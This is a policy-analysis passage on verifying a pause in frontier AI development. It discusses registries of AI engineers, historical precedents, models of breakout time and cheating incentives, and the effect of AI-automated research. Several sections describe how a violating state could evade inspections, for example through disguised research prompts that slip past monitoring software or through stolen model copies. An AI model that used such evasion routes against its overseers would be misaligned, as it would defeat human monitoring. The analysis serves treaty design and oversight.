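| 70,000, from conferences | 159 | 10,500 | 120 | 69,820 |

The largest list would cost about $32 million a year at $200,000 per official, which is a minor concern. More importantly, the government would be tracking nearly 70,000 people who could not restart anything, many of them students. The list would also miss more critical people than the payroll list, despite being longer, because its source consistently leaves out the same kind of person.

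The shortest list would be the least intrusive, but it would include at most half of the critical people even if managers made no mistakes. Anyone planning a violation would try to recruit those it left out. A list of about 5,000 people looks like the best compromise, provided it comes from the right records.

Author lists on papers are among the worst sources for a registry, though they are the easiest to get. They would leave out most of the staff of Anthropic and xAI, which publish too few names. Companies also differ in how freely they give credit, and an author list does not show who joined or left after the paper was published.

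Job titles are a poor way to identify key personnel too. OpenAI and Anthropic call much of their technical staff "Member of Technical Staff", a title that could belong to a pre-training specialist or to someone who builds billing software.

Both guides are especially likely to overlook training infrastructure engineers, who write and run the software that keeps thousands of chips working on one model. The engineers who automated failure recovery in Meta's Llama 3 training run may matter more to a restart than many of the researchers whose ideas went into the model. But infrastructure engineers publish less, their work is often a trade secret, and their credentials resemble those of people who keep a bank's payment system running. Some work for chip suppliers or cloud companies and have never been on a frontier company's payroll.

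Companies have better evidence in their own systems, which record who had permission to start or change a large run, who was on call during it, and whose code it used. The agency could also ask each person on the list to name a few colleagues without whom a run would fail, then look closely at anyone several people named independently. Auditors could check whether a company had doctored its records by comparing them with the history of changes to the training code.

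### The National Register of scientists

The United States once tried to keep a list of all its scientists. In 1950, Congress ordered the new National Science Foundation (NSF) to maintain "a register of scientific and technical personnel", partly to prepare for a national emergency, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring the Science and Engineering Enterprise* (2000). The register recorded where scientists lived, their specialities and the kind of work they did.

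The National Science Foundation (NSF) took over the register in January 1953 and left most of the work to professional societies. According to its *Third Annual Report*, each society would register the people in its field, whether or not they were members, and send duplicate cards to the NSF. In a war, the cards would help the government mobilise scientists and set up "manpower controls". The NSF promised not to use the cards to place people in jobs.

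The United States never went through a general mobilisation in the register's lifetime. By 1964 the register mattered more as a source of statistics than for emergencies, according to *Some results of the 1962 physics roster* (Barisch, 1964). In 1968 it was extended to political scientists, whose skills were presumably of limited use in building weapons. The last registration was in 1970, and the NSF replaced the register with sample surveys, which give the same kind of statistics without a file on everyone.

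In April 1971 the NSF sent postcards to 313,000 scientists who had answered the register's 1970 questionnaire, and 85 percent had replied by 25 May, according to Physics Today. But those replies represented only about half of all American scientists, and people under 30 were underrepresented. Covering half is plenty for estimating salaries, but a registry meant to find people who might not want to be found would need much better coverage, particularly in an industry with so many young engineers.

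The records have also outlived their purpose. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* lists the register's computer files for 1954 to 1970, and the genealogy company MyHeritage lets people search 125,515 of the register's records from 1953 to 1956 by name. This is probably harmless by now, but it is a good reason for the law that creates an AI registry to require the registry's destruction.

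### Clearances for dangerous pathogens

The United States still uses a smaller list, of people individually approved to work with what the government calls select agents, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax or the toxin ricin. Applicants send their fingerprints and a photograph to the FBI, which checks them against electronic records. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 8,902 people at 230 organisations had approval at the end of 2024. That is more than the whole technical staff of the top AI companies by the MIRI estimate. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and barred 18 people, seven of whom were in the United States unlawfully.

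The programme has also lasted, perhaps because it has legal force and a narrow purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* describes it as the only federal oversight of laboratory safety and security with enforceable legal penalties, and notes that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research. Most frontier AI work is privately funded, so an AI registry would need a similar statute.

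A records check can find a conviction or an expired visa but reveals little about a person's intentions. The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, a respected anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, had mailed the letters that killed five people in 2001. Some scientists doubt that conclusion, but if it is right, he was the kind of person who passes such a check.

The pathogen list is a weaker precedent than its size suggests because it controls access to materials. A scientist who retires from anthrax research no longer needs approval, though they still know how to grow the bacteria. An AI registry would have to keep track of people after they lost access to the large clusters.

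### Why treaties rarely list people

Arms control treaties mostly require states to declare things that stay in place or that inspectors can measure. States declare chemicals and plants to the chemical weapons inspectorate, and nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency. By its own count, the agency monitors these with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors cannot monitor engineers this way. The names that states exchange under these treaties are mostly those of inspectors.

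The Security Council made an exception for Iraq in November 2002, when it gave inspectors the right to demand the names of everyone who had worked on the country's banned weapons programmes. Two months later Hans Blix, who led the inspections for chemical, biological and missile programmes, told the council that Iraq had supplied about 400 names. Inspectors could tell that the list was incomplete only because they already knew of more than 3,500 people, from interviews in the 1990s and from documents.

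A foreign inspector who received a Chinese or American registry during a pause could check part of it. The contributor lists of three Chinese models, for example, have 544 names that a complete Chinese registry should include. Anyone outside China would find the other names harder to check.

### A list that spies would want

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal staff records, disclosed that hackers had stolen the personnel files of 4.2 million people, background investigation records on 21.5 million and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials suspected China, which denied responsibility. The stolen records included security clearance applications, in which people had listed their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and some mental health treatment. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew some officers from the US embassy in Beijing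 as a precaution. Anyone who compared the stolen State Department files with a list of embassy staff might have identified CIA officers by their missing files.

A registry of frontier engineers would be much smaller than the records stolen in 2015, but each name would be much more useful to a thief. The 2015 thieves had to sort through millions of ordinary employees to find the few worth recruiting or blackmailing, whereas the agency would already have done that sorting.

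A registry of key personnel can help another country find them, as a German list did in 1945. The engineer Werner Osenberg had compiled it during the Second World War so that Germany could bring scientists back from the front to do research. Part of it turned up at Bonn University and reached Allied intelligence, and an American officer used it to decide which rocket experts to look for. Many German rocket engineers then went to work in the United States under Project Overcast, later called Paperclip. Scher and colleagues cite Overcast as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well.

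Theft of a registry could also put engineers in physical danger. In 2007 the UN Security Council sanctioned several people in Iran's nuclear programme and published their names. One of them, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb attack in Tehran in 2010, and another, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, was shot dead in 2020. Their attackers probably did not need the UN list to identify them, but many infrastructure engineers are much less well known, and a stolen registry could reveal who they are.

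The harm from a stolen registry would depend on how much it revealed that was not public. Foreign intelligence services can already read contributor lists and professional networking sites, so they would learn most about people who appear in neither and about where everyone works now. A registry that was better at finding overlooked people would therefore be more useful to a thief.

### Sharing totals, samples or names

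The simplest way to protect people on a registry is to collect less information about them. An agency does not need fingerprints, debts or family details to know where someone works, and a list of 5,000 short entries can be kept on one computer with no network connection. These measures would have prevented much of the harm from the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, but anyone who obtained the list would still learn the names.

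Another remedy is for each state to keep its own list and tell other states only the totals. Suppose China reports 1,500 people on its registry, with 1,100 still at AI companies and 400 elsewhere. If it moved 40 of its best engineers to a secret laboratory and recorded them as working for a hospital group, the total would still be 1,500. The United States could use the totals to notice a mass departure that China had reported, but hardly anything that China wanted to hide.

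Inspectors would learn more from spot checks. China could number the entries, and inspectors could draw 100 numbers at random and ask to meet those people within a week. If 40 of the 1,500 were working in secret and could not appear, the draw would have about a 94 percent chance of including at least one of them. To keep entries from being rewritten after a draw, China could deposit a short code computed from each entry at the start. If an entry changed, its code would no longer match. Each code would have to include a secret random number, or Washington could work out the names by testing guesses.

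China could still bring an engineer back from the secret laboratory for a day, or leave the 40 off the list from the beginning. The inspectors would also see 100 names in each draw. After four draws they would have met about 360 different people, nearly a quarter of the list.

The MIRI draft would make even this compromise difficult. Under Article IX, the technical body should protect personal details in its reports, but Article X requires it to give the United States and China everything it holds, including registers, without filtering. Each government would therefore be entitled to see the other's list if the body held it. National agencies could keep the lists instead, or negotiators could add an exception for personal data to Article X. Smaller countries might insist on the exception, since the draft would let both powers see their engineers' names too.

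### What a registry adds before and after dispersal

If a team stays together, the company's payroll and door records already show who is there, and resident auditors can compare the two. A registry fixed on the first day of the pause would still help, because it would stop the company from quietly dropping people from its records and would also cover contractors, suppliers' engineers, and anyone who left. For most of the staff, though, it would only duplicate the payroll and create another copy that could be stolen. A sensible government might keep a full registry only for people outside the company and leave the rest to the auditors.

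After dispersal no single employer knows where the team has gone, so the registry would be the main way to track its members. Interviewers would use it to find them, and it would show when former colleagues were gathering at one employer. It would also be the only record that still listed the whole team, which would make it more attractive to thieves just when the engineers are easiest to recruit.

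The registry would also help the engineers' own government call them back. The National Register had that purpose from the start, and a government that broke the agreement could use a monitoring list the same way. In the earlier example of a dispersed team that took nine months to restart, up-to-date contact details might save only a month of searching, because persuading people to leave new jobs takes longer than finding them. Still, a rival that had agreed to dispersal to slow a restart would have some reason to object to the list, even though it would want its own inspectors to use it.

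## How the balance shifts with the length of the pause and with automated research

Dispersing the teams slows a restart, but this helps the other parties only if they use the extra time to notice a violation and act on it. The length of this delay depends on how long the pause has lasted, how many chips have accumulated since it began, and, increasingly, how much of the engineers' work AI systems can do.

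### A test for safety against cheating

An agreement is safe against a violator who needs longer to reach a dangerous capability than everyone else needs to find out and respond:

restart time + time from there to danger > detection time + response time

The left side is breakout time, split at the restart. Both sides start counting on the day the violator begins to cheat.

Suppose, for illustration, that the other parties need 12 months to detect a violation and four to respond, so the agreement is safe if the violator needs more than 16 months. Suppose also that a team back at the old frontier needs another 18 months to reach fully self-improving AI, the midpoint of the one-to-two-year estimate in the September 2026 proposal. Finally, suppose the chips are still in place and the cluster takes four months to prepare.

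After a six-month pause, an intact team takes five months to restart, and a dispersed team, whose members have barely settled elsewhere, takes six. After three years, the intact team takes six months and the dispersed team nine. After ten years, many members of both teams have left the field, so the intact team takes nine months and the dispersed team 24.

The last column of the table accounts for growth in the stock of chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that this stock doubles every six months during a pause. Research speed doubles only once a year, because extra chips bring diminishing returns, so the 18 months halve with each year of the pause. The violator uses only the chips it has on the day it starts cheating.

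| Pause has lasted | Team | Restart time | Time to danger if the chip stock stays the same | Time to danger if the chip stock keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Intact | 5 months | 23 months | 18 months |
| Six months | Dispersed | 6 months | 24 months | 19 months |
| Three years | Intact | 6 months | 24 months | 8 months |
| Three years | Dispersed | 9 months | 27 months | 11 months |
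| Ten years | Intact | 9 months | 27 months | 9 months |
| Ten years | Dispersed | 24 months | 42 months | 24 months |

If the chip stock stays the same, every case passes the 16-month test, mostly because of the 18 months after the restart. Dispersal adds one month after a six-month pause and three months after a three-year one, which is too little to change the result.

If the stock of chips keeps doubling, the agreement fails after three years with either kind of team. After ten years, only the dispersed team takes long enough for the agreement to hold. Doubling every six months for ten years would multiply the number of chips by about a million, which is not plausible. But even if the stock doubled only once a year, the 18 months would shrink to less than one month, and the ten-year results would be the same.

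Detection time matters about as much as chips. If detection took two years, a case would pass only if the violator needed more than 28 months. With an unchanged chip stock, only the dispersed team after ten years would pass. If detection took three years, the median in Beri and Baker's whistleblower cases, that case would pass by only two months.

So for pauses of up to three years, chips and detection determine the answer. The state of the team determines it only in much longer pauses, and only if the violator has no other way to find people. A government that planned its violation years ahead could train new engineers in secret, and might then restart in well under 24 months.

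A short pause with a fixed end is safer than the table suggests. If everyone is due to resume after six months, a party that cheats on the first day gains at most a six-month head start and spends about five of those months restarting. Gan's condition for a safe agreement accounts for this by using the time needed to detect and respond or the time left in the pause, whichever is shorter.

### When the response is to restart

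The test above allows four months for a response without specifying what the response is. If the honest side responds by resuming its own training, its restart time replaces the four months, so restart time appears on both sides of the inequality. The next table repeats the three-year case this way, with an unchanged chip stock and detection after 12 months.

| Violator's team | Honest side's team | Violator reaches danger after | Honest side is training again after | Margin |
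|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 24 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Dispersed | Dispersed | 27 months | 21 months | 6 months |
| Intact | Dispersed | 24 months | 21 months | 3 months |
| Dispersed | Intact | 27 months | 18 months | 9 months |

Dispersing both teams gives the same margin as keeping both intact. A government is worst off if its team disperses while its rival's stays together, and its disadvantage grows with the length of the pause. After a ten-year pause, a violator with an intact team would reach a dangerous level in 27 months, while the honest side would not resume training until month 36.

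Dispersal helps more if the response to a violation doesn't need engineers. Other governments might seal the violator's chips, cut the power to its data centres or destroy them. The honest side's restart time would then no longer matter, and every month that dispersal added to the violator's restart would be a gain. Whether negotiators should want teams to disperse therefore depends a good deal on how they plan to respond to a violation.

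A team that can restart quickly may also deter a violation. A government expects to gain less from secret training if its rival could be training again within months, which is one reason American governments paid to stay ready for nuclear tests. But a government also has to trust that its rival's team is there only to respond, and from outside it can't tell whether a team that could restart in five months is meant to punish a violation or commit one.

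Readiness also makes it easier to end a pause in an orderly way. If both sides can resume on the agreed date, they can raise the limit on training runs gradually and check each step. If only one side can, the other has reason to delay the end or to rehire early in secret.

### A pause of a few years or a halt of decades

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a temporary pause. In its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China stop all new training runs for a time, then resume under joint rules. They pause again in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Semafor quotes Kokotajlo as saying "We're not exactly de-growthers". He presents the plan as a proposal, not a forecast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

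*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial account that quotes the plan at length, gives two reasons against a permanent halt. Treaties end, and if this one ended in a decade or two, the race might resume in worse conditions. A secret project would also have longer to succeed. According to the plan, even a well-run long halt, called Plan S, would plausibly collapse within about a decade. The plan cites the START treaties on nuclear arms, which collapsed after thirty years. This supports the claim that treaties end, but thirty years is much longer than a decade.

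Plan A would need capable teams when training resumed, and safety research would keep them busy until then. The plan would also leave departing engineers with fewer secrets to give away, because frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and open their research to one another. The engineers' unwritten skills would still be useful to a new employer.

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last decades. Their conditions for lifting it include a consensus that methods for controlling advanced AI work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. None of these conditions has a target date. A frontier team paid to wait for them might retire first, so keeping it ready would become less useful each year. A slow restart would also suit the purpose of the halt.

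The two camps agree on more than this suggests. The Plan A team says that the best versions of a long halt would be openly temporary, last several years, and be followed by a planned resumption. The team would prefer Plan S if it thought the deal was stable and that somewhat more capable AI would do little for safety research. On cheating, *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

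The strongest objection is that unused chips and software methods accumulate during a slowdown. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a post by Tom Davidson, compares them to dry tinder. If the agreement collapsed, a party could apply the banned methods to a much larger stock of chips, and AI systems might improve their successors far faster than they would have without the agreement. The post adds that a defector could gain a large lead almost at once, and that more companies and countries would be able to defect over time.

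How much this matters depends on how bad things would be without a deal. Davidson thinks that someone who is 99 percent sure of extinction without a deal has little to lose from a faster collapse. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, and expects a shortage of chips to keep progress slow, could lose a great deal. An intact team would be the group best able to use the stored methods on the first day after the pause ended, so keeping one together would make rapid progress at that point somewhat more likely.

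Plan A's solution is for each country to build its new data centres where its rival could reach them more easily, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, the rival would move to seize the chips and the owner would destroy them first. This needs no engineers, so it would work equally well whether teams stayed together or dispersed. But both governments would have to place some of their most valuable equipment within a rival's reach, and no country has done anything like that with its computing industry.

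### A model of the shrinking response window

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled how long a pause could hold before cheating became too tempting. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader. At the start, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress.

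If only the leader halts, the follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In an agreed pause neither side advances, so the gap stays the same, but chips keep accumulating. A follower that started cheating after one year would catch the frozen leader in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would do so in 5.7 months. The leader's response window, the time it has to detect and answer a violation, therefore shrinks even though its lead looks unchanged.

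Gan then treats the agreement as a game. Each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances and the other fails to respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Gan derives these payoffs from assumed values for survival and for control over the future, and from assumed chances of catastrophe: 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do.

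A cheater that gets caught in time is back in a race and receives 1.0. If inspectors have a 32 percent chance of catching it in time, the expected value of cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. This modest chance of detection is enough to remove the gain from cheating, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times the most that either country would pay for in the example.

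As the window shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster to keep the same chance of catching them in time, and that costs more. A government will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from cooperating, which is 1.5 here. The cost reaches that limit when the window falls to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The table shows how this date moves when Gan changes one input.

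| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would still accept the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
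| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Shared safety research adds 6.6 months. Gan simulated its effect over a 36-month pause and found that it cut the chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same cut to the assumed 10 percent makes cooperation worth more and cheating less tempting. Halving the cost of monitoring adds 12.9 months, and might add more if the pause were longer, because by month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

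Each month that the leader needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. The follower's catch-up time is never more than 12 months and the window has to be at least 6.9, so a leader that needed more than about five months to restart could not sustain the agreement even at the start. With the earlier illustrative figures, an intact team would restart just quickly enough, but a dispersed one would take too long.

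That conclusion is too harsh, because Gan assumes the violator trains at full speed from the first day of cheating. If the follower's own team needed five months to restart, the leader would regain most of what it lost. The harm to the leader comes from being slower than its rival, as in the earlier table with one intact team and one dispersed team.

The dates also depend on what counts as winning. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because it restarts on schedule with far more computing power. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

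The agreement's timing also depends on the assumed risks. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

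In the model, catch-up time would stay at 12 months if the stock of chips stopped growing. On that basis, negotiators have a stronger reason to limit new chips than to disperse engineers, and a reason to want the honest side's team kept together.

### How notice periods and end dates affect teams

Agreements can also end lawfully, and their terms determine how much warning each team gets. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at eight arms control and environmental agreements and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

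Finke recommends a first phase of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions under which development could safely continue. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the phase by two years or end the agreement. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with twelve months in the MIRI draft.

The four-month figure is based on how long a data centre takes to build. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members of the agreement with that much notice could be competing again by the time the newcomer was ready to train.

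This leaves out the engineers. An intact team that needs four months to prepare its cluster and one month for trials would be about a month late. A dispersed team that needed nine months would be five months late, so its government would have reason to give notice early, before it was sure it wanted to leave. A short notice period therefore works better with intact teams.

Fixed end dates have a different weakness. Finke warns that developers who are confident that the agreement will lapse will spend the time before it does preparing to speed up, and that negotiators might have to amend the limits to cover those preparations. A company that knew the date could rehire its former engineers a year ahead, so dispersal would hardly delay a restart unless it was unexpected.

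Gan says the dates are conditional on the chosen inputs and are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Finke graded each type of ending by judgement against criteria such as accuracy and respect for sovereignty, and assumed that China was about seven months behind the United States. Neither the dates nor Finke's recommendations are empirical measurements, and both are more useful for showing which terms depend on one another than for setting a number of months.

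### How much AI research AI systems already do

The argument so far assumes that a restart needs experienced people, but that assumption is weakening. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that its AI system Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic also counted about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. That is six times the number of human technical staff at all the top companies together, which Scher and colleagues estimate at 5,000, although an agent may run for only a few minutes and is no substitute for a whole engineer.

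The 26 percent figure is based on the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to the definition quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Claude leads a task when it "can complete most of [a] task end-to-end" from a brief instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work reached at least the level below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none of it was fully autonomous.

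Anthropic measured itself, using its own work records and messages. It acknowledged that companies have no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The company suggested that a third party could validate such figures. It has reason to want a high number, which impresses investors, but also a careful one, since it has been arguing that the industry should slow down.

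People are not good at judging how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks and let them use AI on a random selection. They believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than those of 2026, so the result shows little about how useful Claude is now. It is still a good reason to prefer timed comparisons to a company's impression of its own work.

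The share of work that AI leads also differs from the speed-up. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 percent, research would go ten times as fast. The last tenth would then determine the pace, and for now people do that part. They choose the projects, notice when a result is wrong and decide what to run on scarce chips. Gan's paper is a small example. Claude derived and checked algebra and wrote simulation code under Gan's direction, and Gan checked the output.

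### When computing power can replace people

Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Most of this work needs both experts and chips until AI is good enough to do it. After that, a violator needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and doesn't have to recruit researchers, pay them or persuade them to keep quiet. A model small enough to run on consumer hardware would be very hard to find.

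If computing power turns out to be the main constraint on frontier research, a violator with thousands of automated researchers would still have to wait for its experiments to run. In that case, chips would become more important.

If AI systems can fill the jobs, the restart time in the earlier formula falls. A company no longer has to find its former staff, and the trials are shorter because a stored model loses no knowledge during the pause. In the ten-year example, the dispersed team's restart time would drop from 24 months to around five. The 15 months that dispersal had added would disappear, and the 18 months from the old frontier to danger would presumably shrink too.

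Research that is mostly automated but still needs supervisors is a more difficult case, and it is closer to what Anthropic reports. Suppose that 30 good engineers directing AI agents could do what 300 did before. A violator would then need only 30 willing people from those 300, which is much easier than reassembling the whole team. The smaller team would also be less likely to be exposed. At the 1 percent reporting rate assumed earlier, a team of 30 would have about a 26 percent chance of exposure in a year, compared with 95 percent for a team of 300. Partial automation therefore makes dispersal less effective well before AI can do the research alone.

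As automation advanced, keeping teams together would do less to preserve a government's readiness to restart development, because AI could do the work without them. But experienced engineers could still find hidden research in another company's code, judge whether an AI system's work was sound, and tell inspectors what a covert project would need. A government might reasonably pay some of them a stipend to stay on as inspectors when it no longer made sense to keep all of them as a reserve.

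A registry of key personnel would also become less useful. While a few supervisors still mattered, the list could be shorter, but each missing name would matter more. Once chips and a model were enough to do the research, inspectors would need to track chips and copies of model parameters instead. Copies are much harder to track than people because they leave no employment or social insurance records and can be made as quickly as a file can be copied. The one advantage is legal, because, as Scher points out, monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer objections than monitoring people.

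### Freezing or withdrawing the models

A pause that only forbids new training would leave existing models unchanged and in use, as the MIRI draft does. The best models would keep their skills, so ten years later they could still do the same share of AI research as on the day of the halt. Inspectors would have to stop people from using them for that research.

Scher describes two ways to do that. Software could read users' prompts and models' answers and flag restricted research, but users might disguise their work. Running a model also takes few chips, so the software would have to cover nearly every cluster. Alternatively, inspectors could allow chips to run only approved models. The closest precedent is the digital locks that film and music companies use against copying, which have a poor record. Officials would also be guessing which models to approve, because testing cannot currently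 prove that a model is unable to do AI research.

An agreement could also stop anyone from building such models. Scher gives the example of a rule that would cap computer code at 5 percent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. The rule would work best if it took effect before the models existed. Companies already have models that lead a good part of their research, so it would now mainly limit those models' successors.

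If a pause began with the withdrawal of the most capable models, lawful companies would have to restart with people, and whether their teams had stayed together would matter again. Those people might be out of practice. An engineer who had spent two years supervising AI agents might need some time to get used to writing and debugging training code by hand again. Restarting could therefore take longer than it would have after the same pause in 2022.

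A company can withdraw a model without deleting it, and inspectors cannot easily prove that every copy is gone. Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state, so a rival government might hold a stolen copy. Nobody can recall a model whose parameters are already public, which is one reason Plan A advises against publishing the parameters of frontier models.

If the violator kept a copy of a withdrawn model and the honest side had deleted its own, the honest side would have to rely on human researchers and would respond more slowly. Negotiators could reduce that risk by storing one copy of each withdrawn model under joint seal, to be released if inspectors confirmed a violation. The sealed copy would do part of the job of an intact team at a tiny fraction of the cost, but both governments would have to guard it against theft throughout the pause.
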